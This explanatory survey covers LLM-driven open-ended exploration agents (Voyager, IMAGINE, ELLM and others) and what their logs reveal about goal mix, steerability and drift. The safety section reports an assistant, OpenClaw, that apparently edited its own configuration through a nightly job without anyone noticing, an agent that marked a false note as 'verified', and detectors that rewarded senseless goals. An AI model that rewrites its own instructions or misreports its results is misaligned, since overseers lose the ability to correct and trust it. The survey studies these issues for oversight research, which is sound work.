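# What LLM-driven open-ended exploration experiments record about goals and skills

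## What an exploring agent can record, and the questions put to the records

An open-ended exploration agent chooses its own tasks, whereas most AI systems work on tasks that a person gives them. The agent proposes something to try, tries it, works out whether it succeeded, and uses the result when it chooses again. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, call such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". Since 2023, some of these agents have used a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, to write their goals in ordinary English and often to carry them out.

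Experiments with these agents record lists of goals, success rates, libraries of programs, and curves of progress. These records may also be relevant to two safety questions: whether people can direct what such an agent pursues, and whether what it pursues changes over time without anyone asking. How much researchers can learn from them depends on what each system recorded at each step.

### The loop

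*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description of what the agent is after, together with a function that measures progress towards it. "Find a red object" therefore becomes a goal only once something can check whether the agent has found one. In the paper's basic loop, the agent observes its starting situation, samples a goal, acts, and stores what happened. It then relabels the attempt by working out which other goals the same actions happened to achieve, so that a failure at one goal becomes a useful example of another. Finally, it updates its rule for acting, and it may also update its rule for sampling goals and its measure of success. If the measure of success changes, early goals are harder to compare with late ones.

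LLM systems use the same loop with different components. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent in which GPT-4 proposes each task and writes code to carry it out, and a second instance of GPT-4 judges the result. The "update" leaves the models unchanged and adds a program to a skill library and a line to the list of completed and failed tasks, which goes into the next prompt.

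As an invented example, an agent of this kind might propose the goal "fill a bucket with water from the river". Most of the agent's components are Voyager's, but the filter comes from other designs.

| Step | What happens to the bucket goal | Record the step could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The model reads the agent's inventory, position and past tasks, and writes the goal | Full prompt, reply, rival goals, time |
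| Filter or sample | A rule checks that the goal is new and not too hard, and picks it | Score of every candidate, reasons for rejection |
| Attempt | The first program fails for want of iron; the second mines some and makes the bucket | Each program, error messages, states of the world |
| Judge | A second model sees a water bucket in the inventory and answers "success" | Verdict and the evidence for it |
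| Store | The agent saves the program under a numerical code for its description | Library entry, date, any relabelled goals |
| Update | The goal joins the completed list, which shapes the next proposal | The list before and after |

Even this small success is uncertain, because the goal specified the river and an inventory does not show where water came from. If the agent filled its bucket at a pond, the archive wrongly records a success, and only the saved states of the world could show the error.

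### Four sets of goals

The bucket was a proposed goal when the model wrote it, a selected goal once it passed the filter, an attempted goal once the agent ran code for it, and an achieved goal once the judge said yes. Most goals drop out somewhere on the way, and they do not drop out evenly. Here is an invented run with 100 proposals:

| | Gathering | Crafting | Fighting | Building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
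| Proposed | 40 (40%) | 30 (30%) | 10 (10%) | 20 (20%) | 100 |
| Selected | 10 (25%) | 16 (40%) | 4 (10%) | 10 (25%) | 40 |
| Attempted | 10 (33%) | 12 (40%) | 2 (7%) | 6 (20%) | 30 |
| Achieved | 9 (60%) | 5 (33%) | 1 (7%) | 0 (0%) | 15 |

The filter removed most gathering goals as near-copies. Time ran out before the agent attempted ten of the goals it had selected. It was good at gathering and very bad at building. The skill library holds programs for achieved goals. Anyone who had only the library would conclude that the agent was a gatherer with no interest in building, although a fifth of its proposals were for buildings. If the agent later learns to build, its achieved goals will change sharply while its proposals stay the same.

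Relabelling complicates this further because it can add achieved goals that nobody proposed. For example, if the agent fails to build a hut but picks six flowers on the way, relabelling can record picking six flowers as an achieved goal. An archive therefore needs to mark which achievements the agent intended.

The sets also influence one another. *SkillHarness* (2026) presents a computer-use agent that, before executing anything, looks for gaps in its skill library and proposes candidate tasks to fill them. By design, its proposals shift to other tasks as the library fills up.

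### What a run computes and what survives

A program computes many numbers during a run and saves some of them to disk. The rest disappear when the program overwrites them or stops. Researchers publish some of the saved numbers.

In *MAGELLAN*, for instance, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) train an agent that predicts its own chance of success at each goal. The method keeps only the goals and outcomes of the most recent episodes and the last several versions of the predictor. These are enough for the agent to compare its present ability with its recent past, but researchers can't reconstruct the predictions from the start of a long run unless they logged them separately.

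In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put coding assistants, LLM programs that write and run code, on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left each one there for thirty hours without a task. The simulator saved the complete state of the world every 60 ticks of its clock and every change in between, so the researchers could replay any moment. They also kept the agents' transcripts and memory files. The timelines in the paper are much coarser. An LLM labelled each stretch of transcript with an activity from a fixed list and merged any stretch shorter than five minutes into its neighbour. A goal that an agent announced and dropped within two minutes therefore appears in the transcript but not in the timeline.

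Some condensed records omit information that researchers need. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) ends each exploration task by archiving a written report, updating a map of its skills and adding one to its usage counters. The counters are useful to the agent, but researchers can't tell from a count of twelve whether the uses came in the first hour or the last, and would have to get the timing from the dated reports.

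What an agent saves also changes what it does next. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built a small agent that wrote its own tasks and kept a long-term memory file. When it saved the result of a task but not the task itself, it set itself the same task again in the next run. Its goals were most varied when it saved the task, the action and the outcome together.

### Terms for ability and change

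Competence is the probability that the agent reaches a given goal when it tries. It can't be observed directly, but three successes in ten tries suggest a value of roughly 0.3. Learning progress is the change in competence over a stretch of training, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 is progress of 0.4. Absolute learning progress ignores the sign, so a fall from 0.7 to 0.3 also counts as 0.4, and an agent that picks goals by this measure will return to goals it is forgetting how to reach. Systems use different formulas to estimate these quantities.

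Steerability is how far, and how predictably, an agent's goals change when a person changes its instructions, examples or feedback. Researchers have studied the idea more carefully in work on text and images. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts and measured the gap between the change requested and the change made. They split this error into miscalibration (too much or too little of the requested change) and side effects (changes nobody requested). Side effects were large. The best model had a median score of 0.718, where 1 means that all the movement was off the requested direction.

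The same split applies to goals. Say a user asks the invented Minecraft agent to raise building from 20% of its proposals to 40%. Building rises to 30%, and fighting falls from 10% to zero. The agent made half the requested change, and the whole increase came from cutting fighting, which the user never mentioned.

*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) draws a second distinction, between what a model can produce and what people can get it to produce. Participants saw an image that a model had generated and tried to get the same model to reproduce it. Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, even though the model had already produced the target. Similarly, an exploring agent that builds nothing after a request to build might be unable to build, or might have ignored the request. The two cases differ in the agent's proposed goals but not in its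 achieved goals. Measurements of steerability also depend on the method, and *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) accordingly defines steerability as how strongly a given set of interventions shifts outputs under fixed scoring. A claim that an agent is steerable means little unless it names the instruction that changed and the set of goals counted.

The usual definition of drift does not fit an exploring agent, because it requires an assigned goal to measure from. An exploring agent has none, or only something as loose as Voyager's instruction to discover diverse things. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. In its experiments, agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with an assigned goal, such as low emissions, while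 emails and news pushed against that goal. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without the pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term in much the same way.

Goal-distribution drift is a change over time in the mix of goals an agent proposes or pursues while its instructions stay the same. Drift is not a fault in itself, since designers hope that an agent that masters wooden tools will move on to iron ones.

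### Why safety researchers would measure this

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, asked whether people can productively and predictably control the creativity of open-ended systems. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues for building such systems and for doing the safety work at the same time, since the safety solutions may depend on how the systems are designed.

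The most developed safety argument for measuring steerability and drift comes from *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025). Safety tests usually assume a fairly static model with a fixed objective. A system that keeps producing new behaviour can pass a test today and later do things the test never covered, and guidance that worked early can stop working as the agent's skills grow. On this view, measuring steerability would show whether instructions still have an effect, and measuring drift would give some warning that an old test no longer represents what the agent does.

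The paper relies largely on formal argument and reported incidents, so it does more to show that the worry is coherent than to show how often the trouble occurs. In one incident, the open-source assistant OpenClaw reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. Experimenters therefore have to check whether an agent's instructions have stayed the same, using dated copies of the instructions as well as the goals.

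Agents that read their own history may also pick up drift from it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents hold to an assigned goal well under pressure, but often drift when their context contains the work of weaker agents that had already drifted. Exploring agents routinely consult old goals before they write new ones. However, the experiment used an assigned goal of maximising profit, so it did not test whether self-set goals spread in the same way.

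### Five questions

The same five questions apply to every system:

1. What mix of goals did the agent propose, try and achieve?
2. Can one trust the recorded successes?
3. Did the mix change during the run?
4. Did a change of human direction change it?
5. Was the cause the agent's competence, its surroundings or the goal generator's preferences?

The first and third questions can be answered mostly by counting, if the system saved the right sets with dates. The island experiment shows why the others are harder.

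Under the memory template, agents were to reserve the label "verified" for things they had tested. Agent 12 applied it to the claim that jumping barely lifts the body and is useless for climbing, although other agents repeatedly climbed by jumping. Eight agents recorded reaching the island's highest point, and Cloos and colleagues could confirm from the replays that all eight had. Using the notes alone, they could not have distinguished these true entries from the false one.

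The researchers ran five more agents with a shorter system prompt and without the file that described the agent as curious and easily bored. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is a fairly weak test of whether people can steer the agents, because there were only five runs, the comparison covered which activities occurred but not the share of each, and nobody asked the agents for anything in particular. In the experiment by Nachkov and colleagues, a user asked for more novelty and the agent adjusted its tasks in the next run, but it did not save the feedback, so the effect soon wore off.

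Of the five questions, the hardest to answer is what caused an agent's behavior. Agent 12 spent most of its thirty hours laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat. This could reflect a preference, but its notes also listed climbing as a dead end, so a false record of its own competence may have kept it from trying other activities. The environment also played a part, because the world reset every hour and erased anything that would have taken longer to build.

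There is decent evidence that the generator matters too. On the same island, agents running on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 took up a much narrower range of activities than those running on Claude Opus 4.7, but each model also had its own coding tool, which may account for some of the difference. Nachkov and colleagues' agent, left to itself, wrote calculators, password generators and prime-number checkers, which are common exercises in training data. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) found that agents without a task settled into building projects, investigating themselves or philosophising, and it suggests that these patterns likely come from training data and architecture.

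To separate the three causes, an experimenter would have to copy an agent mid-run and change one thing at a time: the skills, the world, or the model that writes the goals. This requires saving all three at the same moment. The island's simulator can already pause and resume worlds and agents.

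## Exploration histories before language models (2009 to 2020)

Agents that set their own goals existed well before language models. Their goals were lists of numbers, such as a target position for a ball, and a short formula chose among them. The early records are easier to interpret than later ones because anyone who knows the formula can usually work out why the mix of goals changed.

*Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (Péré, Sigaud and colleagues, 2018) traces the main family of these systems, known as intrinsically motivated goal exploration processes (IMGEPs), to a 2009 paper by Baranes and Oudeyer. "Intrinsically motivated" means that the agent gets no outside reward and scores its own attempts.

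### One attempt, step by step

In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) set out the algorithm and ran it on a real robot arm with two joysticks in front of it. One joystick steered a toy robot that could hit a ball, and the ball set off lights and sounds. The other joystick did nothing.

Each attempt has a context *c* (how the movable objects sit beforehand), behaviour parameters *θ* (32 numbers that fix a five-second arm movement) and an outcome *o* (310 numbers describing how each of 15 objects moved). After some random movements to fill its memory, the agent repeats four steps:

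1. It picks an object and samples a goal *g*, which is a movement for that object.
2. It searches its memory for the attempt that came closest to the goal from a similar starting point. If *c′* is a stored context and *o′* the object's stored movement, it picks the attempt with the smallest ‖*g* − *o′*‖² + ‖*c* − *c′*‖².
3. It adds a little random noise to the parameters of that attempt.
4. It runs the new movement and saves the triple (*c*, *θ*, *o*).

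In an invented example, an agent's goal is to leave a ball at position 0.8 on a line, and its memory holds attempts that left the ball at 0.1, 0.6 and −0.4. The agent varies the closest attempt, which ended at 0.6, but the new movement clips the ball and sends it to −0.9. The agent saves this attempt even though it missed the goal badly. If the agent later samples the goal −0.8, this attempt will be the closest in its memory.

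The agent can reuse saved outcomes because each one records what happened, not the goal. It can compute the distance from any saved outcome to any goal, even one sampled thousands of attempts later, without moving the arm again. Each outcome also covers all 15 objects, so a movement aimed at the left joystick also produces data about the right joystick. ACES, a later system that generates programming puzzles, similarly aims at a target and builds on stored examples near it.

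The triple leaves out the agent's goal, which the agent doesn't need in order to reuse a movement. The general algorithm does pass the goal and the agent's progress score to a wider store of knowledge, but the memory used to pick movements works without them. A researcher who had only the triples could reconstruct everything the robot achieved but almost nothing about what it was trying to do.

The memory also records only distances, not whether each attempt succeeded. After 5,000 attempts, the robot had 5,000 exact solutions, each to some goal but almost never to the one it was aiming for.

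### The experiments

The 2017 robot experiment was small, with three runs of 5,000 attempts for most conditions, and it could not separate agents that chose objects by learning progress from agents that chose them at random. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) published a much larger set of experiments under the same title. They used three environments:

- a simulated arm that could use sticks to drag toys (100 runs per condition, 100,000 attempts each);
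- a Minecraft scene in which a pickaxe breaks blocks that stand in front of a cart (20 or 42 runs, 40,000 attempts);
- the robot with the joysticks (6 to 23 runs, about 20,000 attempts).

They divided the space of each object's end positions into a grid and calculated the share of cells that the object reached at least once. The table gives medians.

| How the agent chose what to practise | Stick (simulation) | Pickaxe (Minecraft) | Right joystick (robot) | Ball (robot) |
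|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements, no goals | 0% | 6% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Always the same hard object | 0% | 7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| A random object each time | 36% | 35% | 11% | 1.0% |
| The object with most learning progress | 61% | 45% | 18% | 1.1% |
| A fixed order designed by experts | 67% | 51% | 17% | 0.9% |

The agents that always practised one hard object are the most interesting case for steerability. The experimenters had complete control over their goals, and on the robot every goal was about the ball. These agents never learned to move the ball because they never learned to use the joystick. The experimenters' control would therefore show up in a record of attempted goals but not in a record of achieved goals. Practising objects in a fixed order also gave people complete control and worked about as well as choosing goals by learning progress, but the designers had to know the right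 order in advance.

The order matters because practising with one object can lead the agent to move another. Another set of curves shows this by plotting how often an object moved while the agent was practising with a different one. In Minecraft, an agent acting randomly found the pickaxe in 0.04% of episodes and never moved the cart in 800,000. When the agent practised navigation, it found the pickaxe about 10% of the time. It broke blocks about 1% of the time when practising with the pickaxe, and reached the cart about 8% of the time when practising on blocks. To draw these curves, the researchers needed to know both the intended object and the actual movement for each attempt, a pairing that the triple omits.

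Coverage tends to overstate skill. Agents guided by learning progress moved the cart to a median of 360 different places. When Forestier and colleagues then asked them to move it to 1,000 chosen positions, they came close enough in a median of only 11% of cases. An archive of varied outcomes is therefore weak evidence that the agent can produce a given one on request.

### Learning progress and the order of practice

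The general algorithm can measure learning progress around a single goal. The experiments used a coarser version, with one estimate of learning progress for each object, or "module".

When the agent tries a goal, it looks up the outcome of the most similar goal it tried before in a similar context. Its progress is the old outcome's distance from the current goal minus the new outcome's distance. If the ball used to end up 0.3 away and now ends up 0.1 away, progress is 0.2. The agent makes this comparison in one attempt in five, when it adds no noise to its movement, and keeps a running average of its progress for each object. It picks a random object 20% of the time and otherwise favours objects with high averages.

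On the robot, an object whose average learning progress is negative gets no share of the favoured 80%. The rule therefore uses signed rather than absolute learning progress, so an agent mostly avoids anything it is getting worse at.

Curves of these running averages over time, plotted for two agents in each environment, come closest to showing the order of practice. In the simulation, progress rises first for the hand, then for the sticks, then for the toys. In Minecraft, it rises for navigation, then for the shovel and pickaxe, then for the blocks, and finally for the cart, which one agent discovered after 14,000 episodes and the other after 26,000. The agents progressed in much the same order but at different times, so averaging runs would blur the sequence.

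These curves show estimated progress, not counts of goals, but for the simulation one can roughly convert them. If progress is 0.15 for a stick, 0.05 for the hand and zero for the other 13 objects, the stick gets three quarters of the favoured 80% plus one fifteenth of the random 20%, or about 61% of all goals. The hand gets about 21%. Random selection also directs about 13% of all goals to the ten objects that the arm can't control, such as a cat and a dog that wander on their own.

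The robot used a different formula that reduces the differences between objects. As long as no average is negative, the most favoured object gets at most about 2.7 times the favoured share of any other object with positive progress, however far apart their curves are. A tall curve in the robot experiment therefore overstates how much the agent practised.

Even so, these records can explain drift unusually well. The agent draws goals for each object at random throughout the run, so only the share of goals given to each object can change, and it changes because the estimates of progress change. The agents that picked objects at random are a useful control because their mix of goals was constant by design. What they achieved still changed a great deal as they discovered new objects.

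An average over a whole object can also hide changes in individual skills, so an agent that is getting better at pushing a joystick left and worse at pushing it right might show no progress.

### When the agent learns its own goal space

In all of these experiments, engineers had decided which numbers described a goal. Péré and colleagues tried to remove this step. They first trained a neural network on images of an object in various positions, and it learned to compress each image into a few numbers. The program controlling a simulated arm then sampled goals from this compressed space. With some kinds of network, the program explored about as well as it did with a space designed by hand.

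Péré and colleagues froze the network before exploration began, which they describe as a potential limit of the method. Freezing it makes record-keeping easier, because a given set of coordinates refers to the same goal throughout.

Later systems kept training the network on what the agent discovered, which makes their logs much harder to compare over time. For example, the coordinates (0.2, 0.7) might stand for "ball in the top left corner" early in a run and "ball in the centre" after more training. A log of coordinates would then appear to show an agent repeating one goal when it had switched to another. The log can just as easily appear to show drift when the agent is pursuing the same goal and only the coordinates for that goal have changed.

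Researchers can solve this by saving the original images and every version of the network. They can then run all the images through a single version and compare the resulting coordinates. A goal that the agent sampled but never reached has no image, so researchers need the version in use at the time to interpret its coordinates.

Etcheverry, Oudeyer and Reinke (2020), in *Progressive Growing of Self-Organized Hierarchical Representations for Exploration*, offer a partial solution. Their system, HOLMES, searches for patterns in a continuous version of the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce lifelike shapes. HOLMES starts with one network and, when that network's goal space fills up, freezes it and adds two new networks below it. These can split in the same way, forming a tree. Every new pattern still passes through the first network, so once that network is frozen, early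 and late discoveries share a set of coordinates.

They also compared this first network with a single large network that kept learning, and found that the two represented 750 test patterns in very similar ways. This suggests the problem may be mild in some settings. However, the method compares how patterns relate to one another, and those relations can stay the same while the coordinates shift.

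HOLMES also provides one of the earliest direct tests of steering. After each split, a program standing in for a human evaluator scored the new goal spaces by how many "animal" patterns they held, and the agent then favoured those with high scores. Over five repetitions, animals rose from 15.4% of discoveries to 26.5%, but the share of dead patterns also rose, from 22.4% to 27.7%. When the evaluator preferred non-animals, animals fell to 4.9%. These figures measure what the agent found, not how often it aimed for an animal.

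### IMAGINE: goals from a partner's descriptions

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) represents goals as short sentences instead of coordinates. The sentences keep their wording when the network changes. The paper's agent, IMAGINE, acts in a simple two-dimensional world, where it can go to places, grasp objects, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. A small grammar describes the 256 goals that are possible there.

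The IMAGINE agent starts without any goals in language. After each episode, a "social partner", a scripted program that stands in for a parent, describes what the agent did. If the description is that the agent grasped a red cat, the agent adds "grasp red cat" to its list of known goals. By design, the partner never mentions 64 of the 256 goals. IMAGINE's successor, LMA3, uses a language model for much of this work.

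The agent can also invent goals by swapping words. If its known goals include "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable and can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Applied to every sentence the partner could say, this method produces 136 new sentences, of which 56 are achievable goals that the partner never mentioned. The rest are ungrammatical ("go bottom top") or impossible ("grow red lamp"). Once invention is switched on, the agent chooses between known and invented goals with equal probability. If it draws evenly within each set, nearly three in ten of its goals are unreachable.

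Agents that invented their own goals succeeded at 76% of the withheld goals, against 51% for agents that did not. The inventing agents had heard about growing animals but never about growing plants, and at first they brought plants food and water equally often. After they began to set themselves goals about growing plants, they learned to bring water, the only thing that makes plants grow.

IMAGINE keeps the sentences it knows, the final state of each episode with the partner's descriptions, and the individual movements for later training. As in the robot's triples, the stored movements do not include the goal the agent was pursuing. Colas and colleagues plot the number of known goals over time, and most appear very early in training. The plot does not show how often the agent chose each goal.

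Recorded successes on invented goals are also less reliable. The agent learns its own success detector from the partner's descriptions, and the partner never describes the withheld goals. In a separate test, the detector scored 0.98 out of 1 on described goals and 0.64 on withheld ones, on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. The agent also retrained the detector during the run, so its standard for success may have shifted.

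The partner limited the agent's goals, because the agent could use only words it had heard. The partner never said "flower", so the agent never invented a goal about flowers, although its world contained them. The partner also influenced the goals less obviously, by placing the objects needed for the agent's chosen goal in each scene. An agent that chose plant goals therefore saw more plants, and probably heard more about them.

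Colas and colleagues varied how much the partner spoke, with five runs per condition. When the partner was present for only 10% of episodes, spread over the whole run, inventive agents did about as well on the withheld goals as uninventive agents whose partner was always present. The inventive agents did significantly better when the same amount of help came at the start, so early guidance had a lasting effect.

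None of these conditions changed what the partner cared about, for example by having one partner talk mostly about plants and another mostly about furniture, so the experiments can't show whether a person's preferences would carry over into the agent's choice of goals. The world was also very small, and the reviewers for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, agreed that the world was quite simplistic. But with only 256 possible goals, it would be easy to test whether preferences carry over by running two partners with different interests and logging every goal the agent chooses.

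## Goals written by a language model: ELLM and LMA3 (early 2023)

IMAGINE could build new goals only from words its scripted partner had used. In early 2023, ELLM and LMA3 replaced that partner with a large language model, whose training text covers far more goals than anyone could script.

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), in which the language model only suggests goals. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LMA3 (Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent), in which the language model also describes what the agent did and judges whether it succeeded.

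### From a caption to a reward

Du and colleagues ran their main test in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, such as placing a table and collecting a diamond. At each step of the game, ELLM does the following:

1. A program called the state captioner fills in a template with the kinds of objects in view, the agent's inventory and any needs, such as hunger.
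2. Codex, an OpenAI language model, receives this caption, the verbs the agent can use, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" It replies with suggestions such as "chop tree".
3. The program deletes any suggestion that the agent has already achieved in the current episode.
4. The agent acts, and a second program, the transition captioner, describes the action. In Crafter, the description is simply the action's name, such as "eat cow".
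5. A neural network called SentenceBERT turns the description and each suggestion into vectors (lists of numbers), and the program compares them.

If *c* is the vector for the description and *gᵢ* the vector for suggestion *i*, their cosine similarity is

Δ(*c*, *gᵢ*) = (*c* · *gᵢ*) / (‖*c*‖ ‖*gᵢ*‖).

The cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, which happens when the phrases are the same or nearly so. The reward is the highest similarity among all the suggestions if it exceeds a threshold *T*, and zero otherwise.

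In an invented example, Codex generates the goals "chop tree", "drink water" and "attack cow", and the agent chops a tree. The similarities between this action and the three goals are 1.00, 0.35 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.99, which Mantiuk and Grotehans used when they rebuilt ELLM around a smaller model, the agent receives a reward of 1.00. "Chop tree" then disappears from the suggested goals until the next episode.

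The deletion step is essential because agents without it learned to repeat a few easy goals. It also changes the mix of suggestions within every episode by design, so a test for drift should compare whole episodes, or the same stage of different episodes.

Du and colleagues made the game harder, so that common sense would matter, by replacing its all-purpose "do" action with verb-noun pairs. This raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones, such as drinking a furnace. Over five training runs, ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode, compared with about nine for agents given only valid goals and an exact check of success, and fewer than three for agents rewarded only for novelty.

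Later comparisons were less favourable to ELLM. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reran ELLM with a newer model on a faster version of Crafter. ELLM scored 28.4%, compared with 24.8% for a standard learning algorithm without a language model, whose scores varied by about 5.7 points between runs. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2024) found that ELLM earned an average reward of 0.3 in Minecraft, while the same standard algorithm earned 4.1.

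### Suggested and rewarded goals

Du and colleagues sorted ELLM's Crafter goals into four groups and compared the suggestions with the goals that earned a reward:

| Type of goal | Examples | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | Chop tree, attack skeleton | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Ignores the situation | Make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
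| Violates common sense | Mine grass, attack plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | Place lava, make path | 5.0% | 0% |

The suggestions are proposed goals, and the rewarded goals are those the success detector counted as achieved. The difference between the columns therefore depends on both what the agent did and what the detector accepted.

The agent never gets a reward for impossible goals because no action can achieve them. It also gets no reward for most goals that ignore the situation, since it can't drink water when there is none nearby. It can still get a reward for senseless goals because the detector counts an action as successful if the agent tries it in front of the right object. An agent that faces grass and chooses "mine grass" gets a reward even if the action has no effect.

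The share of senseless goals rose from 16.4% to 32.4% partly because the other two groups of bad goals dropped out and the shares must still add up to 100%. This explains only a small part of the rise, because senseless goals would have made up only about 20% of the rewards if sensible and senseless suggestions had been equally likely to earn them. Relative to how often Codex suggested them, senseless goals earned rewards nearly twice as often as sensible ones. A likely reason is that they are easy, since grass is everywhere, whereas an agent may have to search for a cow.

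The table doesn't show which goals the agent attempted, because ELLM has no such record. One version of the agent receives all the current suggestions combined into a single vector, and another never sees them and learns only from the rewards. The two did about equally well in Crafter. If an agent chops a tree while "chop tree" and "drink water" are both on its list, we can't tell whether it was looking for water.

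This also limits how people could steer the agent. Changing the suggestions can redirect an agent that never sees them only by changing its rewards and training it further.

### The influence of the prompt

The percentages in the table appear to count repeated suggestions. Du and colleagues also counted each distinct action once, and only 15 of the 51 that Codex suggested were good. Codex evidently suggested a few sensible goals very often and many odd ones rarely.

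The two worked examples in the prompt contained seven of the 15 good actions, including six of the ten that earned a reward. The examples may have strongly influenced the suggestions, although a model would probably suggest chopping trees in such a game without any help.

A second prompt is a better test of steerability, though Du and colleagues did not design it for that. It had one worked example with two suggestions, where the original had two examples with seven. It also added nine rules, including one against suggesting anything impossible or undesirable.

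Codex's suggestions got worse with the changed prompt. The share of sensible goals fell from 64.9% to 34.1%, and the share of impossible goals rose from 5.0% to 24.5%, the opposite of the rules' intended effect. Senseless goals made up 54.8% of rewards. Because the examples and the rules changed together, the comparison can't show which was responsible. Perhaps the seven original suggestions gave Codex a vocabulary of valid actions that the rules couldn't replace.

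The agents trained with the second prompt unlocked about as many achievements as before, although the share of sensible proposals had nearly halved. Most papers plot the achievement curve, which alone would not have revealed this drop.

The list of suggestions can also explain some failures. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which a player needs to mine stone. If an agent never mines stone, the failure is at least partly due to the goal generator and may not mean that the agent is incompetent.

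### Housekeep: a goal generator that answers yes or no

The second set of experiments used Housekeep, a simulated home in which a robot puts misplaced objects where they belong. Du and colleagues chose four scenes, each with one room and five misplaced objects. The robot had to move, turn, pick up objects and place them, so reaching a single goal took many actions.

Here the program listed every pairing of an object with a receptacle and asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, whether the object should go there. A pairing became a goal if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No". The agent earned rewards for picking up objects that were in the wrong place and for putting them in approved places.

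The researchers could then compare the model's answers with placements that people had judged correct:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct placements that the model approved | 85.7% | 87.5% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Wrong placements that the model rejected | 93.8% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 87.6% |

ELLM did better than the other exploration methods in three of the four tasks, and its success rates were much higher in the first two, where the model accepted more of the correct placements. This fits the idea that errors in the goal generator limit what the agent learns, although four tasks are too few to say much about the size of the effect. Some of the errors are debatable, such as accepting a vase on the living room table, which is marked wrong in the official answers.

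This design is much better for record-keeping than the one in Crafter. The program has a full list of the goals the model could have chosen, so the saved answers include the goals the model rejected as well as those it approved. In Crafter, a goal that Codex never suggested is not recorded.

Housekeep also showed a weakness in using language to steer agents. When training switched from the model's goals to the correct placements, the agents that could see their goals consistently got worse at first. Du and colleagues suspect the cause is that the agent receives its whole list of goals as one piece of text, encoded as a single vector. If one goal changes, the vector changes, and the agent has to learn what the new vector means.

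### What ELLM's replay buffer keeps

ELLM learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the learning algorithm draws on repeatedly. According to the published algorithm, each entry is

(*oₜ*, *aₜ*, *gₜ*¹, …, *gₜ*ᵏ, *rₜ*, *oₜ₊₁*),

where *oₜ* is what the agent observed at step *t*, *aₜ* is its action, the *g*s are the *k* suggestions left after the deletion step, *rₜ* is the reward, and *oₜ₊₁* is the next observation.

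The entry contains every remaining suggestion but only one reward, the highest similarity, with no record of which suggestion produced it. In the invented example above, the entry would contain "chop tree", "drink water", "attack cow" and the number 1.00.

In Crafter, researchers can recover the missing information fairly easily. The action's name is also its description, so they can rerun SentenceBERT to find which suggestion is most similar to the name. They need the text of the suggestions for this, because they could not separate the suggestions if the program saved only the combined vector for the whole list.

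The original replies, including the suggestions that the program deleted, are also partly recoverable. Du and colleagues cached Codex's answers and reused them across runs, because a run of five million steps would otherwise have involved 27 hours of waiting for the model and cost thousands of dollars. Researchers could use the caption for a step to look up the reply in the cache.

Housekeep is harder because its transition captioner relies on a simulated sensor that reports which objects are in which receptacles. The agent's small camera images may not be enough, so researchers would need to have saved the sensor's readings or to replay the simulation.

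Recomputing the winning goal doesn't show that the agent achieved it. To test this, Du and colleagues trained a captioner on 847 human-written and 900 synthetic descriptions, and lowered the threshold to 0.5 to allow for more varied wording. The reward function missed 11% of achievements on average. It missed "chop grass" every time, because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) instead of the action. It also gave many false rewards. For example, an agent that chopped a tree was likely to be rewarded for chopping grass as well.

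*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found similar errors in rewards based on cosine similarity in Crafter and two other environments. It also found that false rewards harmed learning more than missed ones. ELLM agents trained with the imperfect captioner unlocked fewer achievements but still did relatively well.

Du and colleagues do not report how the mix of goals changed over time. They plot the number of achievements per episode during training and the success rates on later tasks, but their table of suggested and rewarded goals does not separate them by time. A complete, ordered copy of the replay buffer would be enough to plot how the mix changed. But programs often limit the size of these buffers and overwrite old entries, so researchers may have to save a copy during the run.

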